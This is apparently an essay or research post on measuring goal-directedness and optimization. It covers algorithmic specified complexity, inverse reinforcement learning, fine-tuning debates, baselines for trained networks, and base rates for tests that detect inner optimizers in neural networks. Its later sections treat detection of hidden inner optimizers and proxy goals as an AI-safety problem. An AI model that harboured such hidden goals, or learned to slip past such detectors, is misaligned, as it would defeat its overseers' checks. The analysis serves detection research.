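The observer chooses where to draw the boundary of a system. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. With a game-playing network, we could draw the boundary around all its layers and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The observer also chooses which goals to attribute to the system. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees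 has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

The paper gives a philosophical argument and no formal proof. It describes the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong, because the paper itself mentions usefulness as a way of choosing between frames, and attributing a goal to the rock predicts nothing that we didn't already expect of a rock. A quantity can also depend on a frame and still be measurable. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, anyone with the right instruments gets the same answer. The comparison is limited, since physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another and nobody has a rule for doing this with agency.

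### Drawing the target around the result

Design inferences share a problem with the rock and the broken thermostat. An observer can make any outcome look optimized by choosing the ranking after seeing it. Suppose 20 tosses of a fair coin give HTTHHTHTTTHTHHHTTHTH. If we then rank all 1,048,576 possible sequences by how closely they match this one, it comes first, so its optimization power is 20 bits. Twenty heads would score the same if we ranked sequences by their number of heads.

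If we may rank outcomes however we like, then every process strongly optimizes for wherever it happened to end up. Altair calls this a paradox in the unfinished essay *Draft: Detecting optimization*. The problem is worse with a continuous range of outcomes, because each exact outcome has probability zero and therefore an infinite score.

An observer can also fit a goal to any behavior. A utility function that rewards exactly the moves a mouse made fits its behavior even if the mouse moved at random. A utility function that is zero everywhere also fits, since every policy maximizes it.

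Altair's solution begins with Bayes' theorem. Suppose one coin in 10,000 has two heads. Such a coin always gives 20 heads in 20 flips, while a fair coin does so with probability one in 2^20. After seeing 20 heads, the odds are therefore about 105 to one that the coin has two heads. Now suppose instead that one coin in 10,000 is a gadget that always produces one particular sequence, and we have no idea which. A gadget built for HTTHH and so on makes our result certain, but only one gadget in 2^20 produces that sequence. These two factors cancel, so the odds remain about 10,000 to one against a gadget, and the match is not evidence for one because we chose the gadget to fit the result.

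### Short descriptions

Someone still has to decide which hypotheses deserve larger priors. Altair proposes considering every possible program and giving more weight to shorter ones, as Orseau and colleagues do in the general version of their method. A very short program can produce heads every time, and another can print the binary digits of pi, which look random to anyone who doesn't recognize them.

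Suppose that a program of *k* bits has a prior of 2^−*k* and that chance has a prior close to one. A program that outputs the result *x* has a likelihood of one, and chance has a likelihood of *p(x)*, the probability of *x* by chance. The odds in favour of the shortest such program over chance are then 2^−*K(x)* divided by *p(x)*, where *K(x)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of *x*. The base-2 logarithm of these odds is −log2 *p(x)* − *K(x)* bits.

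Dembski, Ewert and Robert Marks arrived at nearly the same expression from the other direction. They define algorithmic specified complexity as

−log2 p(x) − K(x|c)

where *K(x|c)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* with the help of some background information *c*, such as a list of poker hands. Without *c*, this is the logarithm of Altair's odds. The philosophers Suñé and Martínez also use conditional Kolmogorov complexity, in their case to say which of Dennett's patterns are real. Dembski's critics have no quarrel with this kind of mathematics. Devine (2018), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, recommends a closely related measure, and credits two earlier critics, Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit, with suggesting it.

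Devine gives the example of 200 coin tosses. An ordinary sequence takes about 200 bits to write down. A program that outputs 200 heads has to specify only the number 200, the symbol for heads and an instruction to repeat. This takes a little over 8 bits if we ignore the instructions common to all programs, so the description is about 192 bits shorter.

The same calculation works for imperfect behaviour. Suppose a mouse makes 200 choices between left and right, the cheese is equally often on each side, and the mouse goes the wrong way 20 times. Let *c* be the list of where the cheese was. Given *c*, we can describe the mouse's moves by specifying which 20 choices were mistakes. There are about 2^90 ways to choose 20 out of 200, so this takes about 90 bits. Adding a dozen or so bits for the numbers 200 and 20 brings the total to just over 100 bits, a saving of nearly 100. Maximum entropy goal-directedness,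 converted to bits, is about 106 for the same mouse. The two results are close because both measures score a goal higher when it shortens the description of what the mouse did.

A high score is also hard to get by luck. Every string that scores at least *m* bits has a probability of at most 2^−*m* × 2^−*K(x|c)*. If we write programs in a code that marks where each one ends, the sum of 2^−*K(x|c)* over all strings is at most 1. The probability that chance produces any string scoring *m* bits or more is therefore at most 2^−*m*. This partly answers Felsenstein, who objects in *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024) that the new measure uses the probability of one exact sequence rather than the probability of doing at least as well. The inequality limits the probability of scoring at least as well, but not the probability that a sequence works at least as well in an organism, which is what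 he wanted to know.

Altair has a further reason to expect real goals to be short. If an optimizer is one part of a larger system and contains a representation of its target, that representation has to be much smaller than a full description of the system. This argument covers mesa-optimizers, but not networks without an explicit objective.

### Where short description fails

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every string. Devine thinks this matters little in practice, since any description we find sets an upper limit on the complexity and so a lower limit on the score. The test can therefore establish that a pattern exists but not that there is none, because behaviour that looks random may follow a pattern nobody has noticed.

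Nature also produces many compressible things without a goal, such as crystals, whose structure repeats, and snowflakes, whose branches match. Devine argues that hardly anything we observe in nature is random, so ruling out chance is easy and tells us little. Dembski's filter never compares natural laws with design, which is the comparison that matters.

Useful things need not be compressible. Cosgrove (2024), in *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, argues that the mathematics of information can distinguish order, but not organization, from randomness. A working stretch of DNA takes a long program to describe, and so does a random one. Felsenstein, reviewing Cosgrove in *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (2026), illustrates the converse, that compressible things need not be useful, with a whale whose genes make it grow into the exact shape of a sequoia tree. The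 whale would have high algorithmic specified complexity but would not survive long.

Cosgrove's best example is the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Ewert and colleagues encoded it in 1,376 bits, at 32 bits per character, then used knowledge of the alphabet to compress it to about 205, which gives a score of about 1,171 bits. But 43 random letters in the same encoding would score just as high, so the result rules out random bits but doesn't depend on whether the sentence means anything.

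Cosgrove also objects to Dembski and Ewert's treatment of the Gettysburg Address. They count about 7,286 bits for Lincoln's text and 40 for the description "Gettysburg Address". He replies that the description is a name, not a compression, and that we could just as easily call some random string "Random Sequence #1". He also rejects background information altogether, which seems to me to go too far.

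A program with access to a library can print the speech from its title. The deciding factor is whether the text was in the library before the string appeared. Cosgrove agrees that we would suspect design if Random Sequence #1 came up a second time.

Background information is essential for describing behavior by its goal. For example, a perfect chess player's moves are compressible only to an observer who knows the game. Listed on their own, the moves look patternless. Given the rules and the opponent's moves, a short program can reproduce them by trying every continuation to the end of the game, though it would take impossibly long to run.

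Choosing the shortest description also can't settle everything about a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about inferring both an agent's goal and its way of making decisions from its behaviour. If the learner simply prefers the pair that is simplest overall, some degenerate solutions always remain. This could happen because, for example, a mouse that seeks cheese competently makes the same moves as one that wants to avoid cheese and gets every decision backwards, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

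### Naming, barring and moving

Another remedy is to name the goal before looking, as with Dembski's prespecifications, but then we can only test goals we have thought of. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that we suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They would name a class of goals in advance, here every utility function that depends only on those preferences, and search within it. A good fit is less impressive when the class is larger, so the observer should report the size of the class.

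We can also bar utility functions defined on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues do this by measuring goals about other variables, such as positions in a maze, and they mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. This rule excludes the broken thermostat's goal and the utility function that rewards a mouse for whatever it did. But it is easy to circumvent by accident. If every move leaves a footprint, a goal about footprints is in effect a goal about actions. The rule also excludes goals about a language model's own text, which are the goals people most want to know about.

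Testing the system in new environments is the most informative remedy. A utility function that only lists a mouse's moves in one maze can't be used to predict its moves in another. Altair also suggests this test, along with looking for a criterion and sensors inside the system. Several theorems concern the limits of such testing.

### How far behaviour can identify a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate study what happens when an observer, even one with unlimited data, is wrong about how the agent turns rewards into actions.

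How far an agent can depart from the observer's assumptions without misleading her depends on what she assumed. If she assumed that the agent always acts optimally, any departure can mislead her. If she assumed that it makes mistakes but favours better actions, as in MacDermott and colleagues' model of a single decision, she can be wrong about the pattern of mistakes and still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often in every situation. To get the complete ranking of policies right, she can be wrong only about how reliable the agent is.

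The observer also has to know exactly how actions affect the world and how much the agent discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate expect that small errors in these assumptions would cause only small errors in the answer, but they leave that question open.

Even an observer who gets all of this right may not be able to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. On the icy floor, a mouse that chooses right ends up on the right 75% of the time and slides left otherwise. Suppose choosing left is worth 0.5 to each of two mice, wherever they land. The first gets a reward of 1 when it chooses right and arrives there. The second enjoys sliding and gets a reward of 3 when it chooses right and slips left. Choosing right is worth 0.75 on average to both, so both choose right, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching them on the ice. If the floor dries, choosing right is worth 1 to the first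 mouse and nothing to the second, which will now go left. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard methods can guarantee the correct optimal policy after a change of this kind.

Observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity, and considering a narrower class of goals can too. For example, if we knew that only arriving somewhere could be rewarding, we could rule out the sliding mouse.

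Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that knowing the goal isn't enough either, because we may not know what the agent believes. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to maximize the share of patients who do well. It has learned the exact effects of both in its training environment. Then it meets patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at a level that 40% of the training patients had naturally. Two different models of the world fit everything that anyone has observed:

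| Situation | Do well on A | Do well on B | AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it uses. Of the 40% of patients who had this blood pressure anyway, all did well on B and half did well on A. The other 60% could do well or badly once they take the drug. So the AI must believe that B works for at least 40% of patients, and that A works for at most 80% (half of the 40%, plus all of the other 60%). These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates, the worst case for B would have been better than the best case for A, and we could have been sure that the AI would not choose A.

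Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the AI in more environments tightens such limits. If the AI learns only that something about certain variables has changed, not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if it has learned a proxy for the intended goal and we know nothing about how the two are related. If they assume the proxy agrees with a good outcome at least 90% of the time, past behaviour is still informative, though less than before.

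These theorems count against asking what an agent wants with no restriction on the answer, but they allow narrower claims. Suppose a researcher says that, among goals about the colour or shape of objects, seeking red best predicts an agent's choices, and that it will beat a coin toss by at least 30 bits over the next hundred mazes. She chose the class of goals, the baseline and the mazes, but anyone can run the mazes and might find her wrong. A critic who thinks she left out the real goal can add it and check whether it improves prediction by more bits than it takes to state. Brown and Young's scores for their maze agents passed a test of this kind by predicting held-out choices, which the choice of scoring did not guarantee.

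## What counts as chance: baselines and the fine-tuning debate

The researcher with the red-seeking agent used a coin toss as her baseline. With a different baseline, the same hundred mazes might have given her far fewer bits.

Suppose a mouse follows a ten-move path through a maze to a piece of cheese, and no other ten-move path gets there. A mouse that chose uniformly at random among four directions at each move would take this path one time in 4^10 (1,048,576), so the path scores 20 bits. But the maze has only two junctions, each offering two turns. A mouse that went straight along the corridors and chose at random at each junction would take the same path one time in four, so the path scores only 2 bits relative to that baseline. The other 18 bits are evidence only that the mouse doesn't walk into walls or turn back.

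Both scores are correct, and ten such mazes would give the mouse 20 bits against the corridor walker too.

In a maze we can at least list the possible moves. Physicists and philosophers have argued longer about the constants of physics, where nobody knows what the alternatives were.

### The fine-tuning argument

Physical theories contain constants that physicists have to measure because the theories don't fix their values. Many physicists think life could exist only if several of these constants were close to their actual values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* lists examples. If the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. If the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, had been more than a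 few orders of magnitude larger, galaxies could not have formed, yet theoretical estimates put it at least 10^50 times higher than its actual value. The astrophysicist Fred Adams thinks the habitable ranges are wider than people usually claim, but the dispute about probability arises even if they are narrow.

Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, set out the argument in five steps:

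1. The universe could contain life only if its laws and starting conditions were much as they are.
2. It does contain life.
3. So the universe as we find it is improbable.
4. The best explanation of this improbable fact is that some intelligence created the universe.
5. So such an intelligence exists.

They accept the physics in step 1 and dispute the move to step 3. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, defends the more modest claim that fine-tuning is much more probable under some hypothesis other than chance, whether a designer, many universes or an undiscovered law. This version doesn't need exact probabilities, but it does need the probability under chance to be very low, which requires a baseline for comparison.

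### Probabilities that don't add up

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) raised the normalizability objection in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*. Suppose a constant could have been any positive number, and we have no reason to favour one value over another. It seems fair to give every stretch of the same length the same probability. But the range divides into infinitely many stretches of length one, and their probabilities must add up to one. If each has a probability of one in a trillion, two trillion of them already add up to two. If each has a probability of zero, they all add up to zero. So no uniform distribution over an infinite range exists.

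Colyvan and colleagues point out that if we insist on giving a finite range a probability, it has to be zero, whether the range is a thousandth of a unit wide or a trillion units wide. The narrowness of the life-permitting range, which physicists worked hard to establish, then makes no difference. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Colyvan and colleagues admit that the fault lies partly in probability theory, since similar reasoning would show that an infinitely sharp dart can't hit a dartboard. But supporters of the fine-tuning argument chose to rely on probabilities, so they have to solve this problem.

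One response is to accept the strange "coarse-tuning" argument, in which life requires a constant to lie between, say, 0.001 and 10,000,000. McGrew and colleagues had compared this argument with the usual one. Pruss (2005), in *Fine- and coarse-tuning, normalizability, and probabilistic reasoning*, defends it as rational and questions the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate stretches must add up to the probability of the whole. Without that rule, every finite stretch can have a probability of zero while the whole line has a probability of one. This is consistent, but a narrow range is then no more surprising than an enormous one, which gives up the intuition that made fine-tuning impressive.

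### Restricting the range

In *The Teleological Argument*, the philosopher Robin Collins (2009) replies that we should consider only the values for which we can tell whether life would be possible, which he calls the "epistemically illuminated" range. This range is finite, so a uniform distribution over it adds up to one.

The range grows as physicists learn more, which creates a difficulty. *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference* (2011), a critical blog post, describes what happens if the range keeps growing but the life-permitting part doesn't. If the life-permitting part is one unit wide and physicists understand a range of a thousand units, the probability is one in a thousand. If they extend their calculations to a million units and find no more life-permitting values, it falls to one in a million. Collins could answer that a probability based on our knowledge ought to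 change with our knowledge. But the probability could become arbitrarily small, and if physicists ever understood every possible value, the original problem would return.

The philosopher John Leslie defended a similar restriction with the example of a bullet that hits the only fly on a large empty patch of wall. We suspect a marksman, even if flies cover the wall further away. Colyvan and colleagues object that someone has to choose the size of the patch, and that this choice "needs to be fine tuned". If the patch is too small, hitting the fly isn't surprising, and if it is infinite, the probability of hitting the fly is zero.

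Leslie's intuition about the fly is sound, but it depends on splitting the evidence in two. Given that the bullet landed in the patch, hitting the fly is much more probable if someone aimed at it. We also need to know how probable the bullet was to land in the patch, with and without a marksman. We can estimate this for bullets from what we know about guns, but nobody can estimate it for universes, and restricting the range leaves that part of the evidence out.

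### The priors that physics already needs

Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, argues that the objection would also rule out ordinary theory testing in physics. Any theory with an unmeasured constant needs a prior distribution over that constant before it can give a probability to any data. Suppose that one theory allows a constant to take any value between 0 and 1, while in a rival theory a symmetry fixes it at exactly 0.5. An experiment finds a value of 0.45, give or take 0.2. If we spread the first theory's prior evenly, the probability of this result is 0.4 under the first theory and 1 under the rival. A better experiment then finds 0.50002, give or take 0.00005. The probability of this result is only 0.0001 under the first theory and still 1 under the rival, so the ratio in the rival's favor rises from 2.5 to 10,000. Physicists routinely reason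 this way, and doing so requires a prior that adds up to one.

Adding "and the constant is within 0.00005 of 0.5" to the first theory would raise its likelihood but lower its prior probability by as much, as with Altair's gadget built to fit one sequence.

Barnes gives two reasons why actual physical theories avoid infinite uniform ranges. A rough combination of quantum theory and gravity implies that a particle heavier than the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^−8 kilograms, would be its own black hole. Present theories break down at that mass, which puts an upper limit on masses and energies. Constants without units have no such general limit, but physicists expect them to be somewhere near 1. A distribution that favours values near 1 can cover an infinite range and still have a total probability of one.

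Barnes then calculates the probability that the Higgs field, which gives electrons and quarks their masses, is at a strength that lets atoms exist. This requires the square of the field's strength in empty space, divided by the square of the Planck mass, to be between about 6 × 10^−35 and 10^−33. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the probability of a value in this range is about 10^−33, or 110 bits. For the cosmological constant, Barnes gets about 10^−90, or 299 bits.

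These figures depend heavily on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed. If we instead gave equal probability to every order of magnitude between 10^−60 and 1, the life-permitting range for the Higgs field would have a probability of 2%, or less than 6 bits, because it covers about 1.2 of these 60 orders of magnitude. Barnes replies that we must use the theory to decide which way of writing the constant is natural, and that a clever enough rewriting could make any successful prediction look trivial.

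Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, shows how a theory can settle this. In some theories, the square of an observed mass is the difference between an enormous quantum correction and the square of an unknown parameter. The Z boson has a mass of about 100 GeV, while the correction corresponds to a mass of about 10^18 GeV, so the two terms have to cancel to about one part in 10^32. Fowlie spread the parameter's prior evenly over orders of magnitude and still found that such a theory makes the observed mass about 10^32 times less probable than a theory without the correction does. Other priors didn't help much. To make the observed mass equally probable under both theories, Fowlie had to give the parameter 10^32 times as many orders of magnitude in one theory as in the other, or concentrate its prior almost exactly on the value that produces the cancellation.

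So the low probability need not result from how someone wrote down the constant. But Fowlie compares one physical theory with another, and the result is a reason to look for a theory that doesn't need the cancellation. It doesn't directly support the hypothesis of a designer.

Barnes's upper limit is also the point where present theories stop working, which may not be a limit in nature. Barnes accepts this, because a constant exists only within its theory. The figure of 10^−33 is therefore a probability given present theories, and a better theory could replace it. Colyvan and colleagues add that if physicists did have a distribution that made life-permitting constants extremely improbable, the actual constants would be a reason to doubt the distribution. Barnes largely agrees, writing that such small probabilities prove nothing by themselves and that one of the assumptions behind them may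 be wrong. Barnes's reply answers McGrew and colleagues by showing that physicists can have a usable baseline, but it doesn't show that they have the right one.

Some physicists object to any baseline for the physical constants. James Wells argues that nobody drew them at random, so it makes no sense to call them improbable. Fowlie answers with the example of a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program may be calculating the ten-thousandth binary digit of pi or using a random source. If we can't tell which, we are equally unsure what it will print in both cases, and a probability can express that uncertainty. Likewise, a trained network with fixed weights may always make the same move, but we can still ask how probable that move was for someone who didn't know its goal.

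### Active information

When a search finds its target more often than blind guessing would, we can measure the difference. Dembski and Marks called this active information. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and the search we are studying succeeds with probability *q*, then

active information = log2(q/p)

In the earlier mouse example, a blind mouse gets all ten two-way choices right once in 1,024 attempts. If a trained mouse succeeds half the time, its active information is log2(512), or 9 bits. A mouse that always succeeds has the maximum of 10 bits, and one that does worse than a blind mouse has negative active information.

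Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, develop this into a statistical test. They model an informed search by multiplying the baseline probability of each outcome by e^(θ × score) and rescaling. At θ = 0 the search is blind, and as θ grows it concentrates on the highest-scoring outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues use the same form, with β in place of θ, to model a mouse that pursues cheese imperfectly.

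For a physical constant, the measure compares the baseline probability *p* of a value in the life-permitting range with the probability *q* of such a value given an agent who knows what life needs and always provides it. Because *q* is 1, the active information is −log2 *p*. This measures how much such an agent would have contributed, but it can't show that one existed. Sober's objection to assuming a designer who wants exactly what we observe also applies.

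Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer accept that a uniform baseline is impossible on an unbounded range, so they use the maximum-entropy distribution under a constraint such as a fixed average. Since nobody knows the average, they choose the value that makes life most probable, which gives a lower limit on the number of bits.

The limit can be very low. For a positive constant with a fixed average, the exponential distribution, which falls off steadily from zero, has the most entropy. If life needs the constant to be within 5% of its actual value, the most favourable average gives this a probability of about 3.7%, or just under 5 bits. For Barnes's Higgs range, whose top is about 17 times its bottom, the most favourable average gives 79%, or about a third of a bit, compared with 110 bits under Barnes's baseline. A supporter of fine-tuning would reply that the favourable average is itself tiny compared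 with the Planck scale and needs explaining. That is fair, but it assumes the Planck scale is the natural place to start. Fumagalli is right that the argument doesn't need exact numbers, but with estimates this far apart, even the claim that life is very improbable by chance depends on the baseline.

### No free lunch

Active information takes blind search as the natural baseline, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem applies to methods that search a set of options, each with a hidden score. A method checks the options one at a time, never checks the same one twice, and may use the scores it has seen to choose the next. The theorem shows that, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to options, all such methods do equally well, and none beats picking options at random.

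*Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007) explains the no-free-lunch theorems with a deck of cards. Someone shuffles the deck well and spreads it face down, and you have to find the ace of spades by turning over as few cards as possible. The cards you have turned over give no information about where the ace is among the rest, so every method takes 26.5 cards on average. Likewise, no search method beats another on average when every possible assignment of scores has equal weight, because each option's score is then independent of all the others.

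In his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*, Dembski used the theorem against evolution. He argued that a blind search through all DNA sequences as long as the human genome would never find a working animal. If no other search does better on average, he reasoned, natural selection can succeed only if someone has fitted the search to the problem or vice versa.

Häggström accepts the theorem and agrees that blind search is hopeless. The mistake is to average over all assignments of fitness to DNA sequences as if they were equally probable. If they were, changing one letter of your genome would be as bad as replacing the whole genome with random letters, and would almost certainly be fatal. Given how often human DNA mutates, none of us would be here. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which allows a search to improve step by step.

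Dembski answers that a fitness landscape with this helpful structure must itself have had a designer. Häggström replies that similar causes usually have similar effects, throughout science and everyday life, and that we can generally explain this without a designer. There is no special reason to assume that a uniform distribution describes what nature does when left alone. It is a modelling assumption like any other, and in Häggström's experience it rarely fits physical or biological systems.

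Averaging uniformly over all landscapes assumes in advance that there is no pattern to learn, so it is not a neutral choice even for someone who knows nothing. Häggström (2005) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, an earlier draft of the paper. Suppose we measure the fitness of 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences and find that the two values in every pair are close together, while values from different pairs vary widely. Anyone would expect the next pair to be close too. Under the uniform distribution, though, these measurements don't change our expectations for the next pair.

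Barnes makes a related point about an urn that holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The probability of drawing yellow depends on how the ball is chosen as well as on what the urn contains. If whoever draws the ball ignores its colour, the probability is 1%. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the person has a favourite colour, equally likely to be yellow or purple, and can see into the urn. Then the probability of yellow is about 25%.

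### Default outcomes and default actions

Yudkowsky's original count of outcomes also weights every outcome equally, so the score depends on how we divide the possibilities into outcomes. A mouse that reaches the cheese scores 1 bit if the outcomes are "cheese" and "no cheese", but 4 bits if they are the sixteen squares where it could have ended up.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the count with a default distribution, the outcomes we would expect if nobody acted or someone took a default action. A commenter on the post imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. If we count all possible worlds, pressing the first button takes vastly more optimization than pressing the second, although they are equally easy to press. If the default is a random press, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores none, which seems much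 closer to the truth. But the commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and called finding the right default "the entire problem, basically".

An obvious default baseline is an agent that does nothing. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a post from a 2024 research camp, suggests choosing a reference agent, possibly one that never interferes, and seeing what states the world reaches with that agent in place. An inactive agent works as a baseline if the world changes by itself. But a mouse that never moves has no chance of reaching cheese across the room, so any mouse that gets there would score infinitely many bits. The score also depends on when we measure it, because a mouse may reach the cheese on move ten and wander off on move eleven.

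To use a default, we also have to set aside some of what we know. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. To measure how well your friend is steering, you have to imagine random turns, even though you don't believe the turns are random. You have to forget that your friend is aiming for the airport but remember the streets and everything else. This is easy with a driver but much harder with a network, because we would have to know which part does the aiming before we could imagine the network without it. The fine-tuning argument has the same difficulty, since we can find life surprising only by setting aside our knowledge that we are alive.

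The uniform policy in MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids some of these problems. It spreads probability over actions, usually a finite number of them, and the environment determines the outcomes. But the result still depends on the list of actions. If the mouse on the grid could also move diagonally, the same ten-move path would score 30 bits against random moves instead of 20. Language models are an extreme case. A model that chose uniformly among 50,000 word fragments would write gibberish, so one that writes ordinary English would score hundreds of bits higher in a single paragraph, whatever goal we had in mind.

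### Can a better formula help?

Perhaps the trouble lies partly in the formula. A sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* took the default distribution as given and listed six conditions that a measure of optimization should meet:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
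- The score is zero if expected utility stays the same as in the default.
- More expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its outcomes.

Yudkowsky's measure fails three of them. Suppose there are three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average score, half of log2(3), or 0.79 bits. The default, measured against itself, should score zero but averages 0.72 bits. And if the utility of the worst outcome rises from just below 3 to exactly 3, the score for the middle outcome drops abruptly.

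The sequel proves that any measure that meets all six conditions is expected utility with the default set to zero and some choice of unit. For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility over the default by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This ratio adds no information beyond expected utility, and it isn't a count of bits in any useful sense.

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the last condition. The score is then the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility. If a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time when the default is 50%, the smallest change is 0.32 bits. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0.28 bits for the same mouse because it compares the two distributions in the opposite direction. Garrabrant's measure meets the other five conditions and is still measured in bits. But none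 of the six conditions helps us choose the default, which every measure that follows needs.

### Baselines for trained networks

When studying a trained network, researchers can run other networks in the same mazes and use their success rates as *p*. There are three possible baselines besides random moves.

| Baseline | What a high score can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random moves | Luck | Any rule, learned or built in |
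| The same network with random weights | The network's structure is enough | Anything that training produced |
| An earlier checkpoint | The ability was already there | Whether later training added planning or better habits |
| An equally skilled model known not to plan | That model's way of playing | Other ways of playing without planning |

Random weights are a fairer baseline than random moves, because an untrained network's moves are often far from random. It may go left whatever it sees, and it will then look very capable in a maze with cheese on the left. Researchers should therefore average over many sets of random weights and many mazes.

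An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, can show when the ability appeared. Active information is convenient for this because the amounts from each stage of training add up to the total. Suppose the untrained network does no better than random moves on the ten-move path, a checkpoint halfway through training follows it a quarter of the time, and the final network always does. Then the first half of training contributed 18 bits and the second half contributed 2. The halfway network may have learned only to walk along corridors, or it may be a poor planner. If it already planned well and succeeded 90% of the time, the final network would score only 0.15 bits against it, and that low score would hide the final network's ability to plan.

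To test for planning itself, we need a baseline that plays equally well without planning. The two models will score about the same in familiar mazes, so we have to compare them in new ones, for instance by blocking a corridor that both have learned to use.

Researchers also have to know that the baseline model doesn't plan, but for an ordinary trained network that is the question they are trying to answer. They can avoid this problem by building the baseline themselves, as a table of moves or a set of written rules. They then know how it works, but they have ruled out only the tables and rules they thought to build. A large trained network may contain rules that nobody would have written, and some of those may also lead round the blocked corridor.

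## How common inner optimizers are: base rates and false alarms

Suppose researchers build a test that flags 90% of the networks that contain an inner optimizer and 5% of those that don't. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real test. Even with this test, a flagged network may be unlikely to contain an inner optimizer if few networks contain one.

### What a flag is worth

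Suppose a test flags 90% of networks that contain an inner optimizer and 5% of those that don't. If 1% of 10,000 networks contain one, the test flags 90 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged networks, or about 15%, contain an inner optimizer. If half of the 10,000 contain one, the test flags 4,500 of them and 250 of the others, so about 95% of the flagged networks contain one.

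| Base rate | Flagged network has one | Unflagged network has one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

If a detector flags 90% of networks that contain an inner optimizer and 5% of those that don't, a flag multiplies the odds that a network contains one by 18, whatever the base rate. A flagged network is therefore more likely than not to contain an inner optimizer only if the base rate is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

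A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two flags then multiply the odds by 324, which raises the probability of an inner optimizer from a base rate of 1% to 77%. But if good learned habits cause false alarms in both tests, the tests will tend to flag the same networks, and the second flag will add little evidence.

The base rate also depends on which networks we count. Most image classifiers probably do no optimizing of their own, so a rate that includes them is little help in judging a language model trained to carry out long projects. And people may mostly test models they already suspect, which would make inner optimizers more common among tested networks than among networks in general.

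### Doing without a prior

The problem is worse in the design debate, because nobody knows how often universes or bacteria have designers. In an appendix to his 2005 paper, Dembski argues that we should do without priors. He objects that Bayesian methods require priors, which nobody has a rational way to choose, and that we lack evidence for how probable anything would be if it were designed. He would let Bayesians choose only among the hypotheses that his own method failed to eliminate.

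His method can work without a prior when the probability under chance is so small that almost any reasonable prior would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose only one county clerk in 10,000 would rig a ballot draw, and a clerk who did would produce a record as lopsided as Caputo's half the time. A fair draw produces such a record about once in 52 billion attempts, so given that record, rigging is still about 2.6 million times as likely as a fair draw.

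With our illustrative test and a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1 in 2,100 before a flagged network had a 95% probability of being an inner optimizer. Requiring a long run of successes may not lower the rate that far, because false alarms about trained networks come mainly from networks that perform well without searching. A mouse that tosses a coin at each turn will rarely get 20 turns right, but a mouse with good reflexes may get all 20 right every time. A test can therefore have a high false-alarm rate even if a network choosing at random would almost never pass it.

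For our test, Sober would report the factor of 18 and leave out the prior. This is honest when nobody knows the base rate, and readers can combine the factor with their own base rate. Bayesians reply that without a prior, neither Dembski's method nor Sober's yields a probability of design. Someone deciding whether to release a flagged model needs that probability, or at least a range for it, and will assume a base rate even if she never writes it down.

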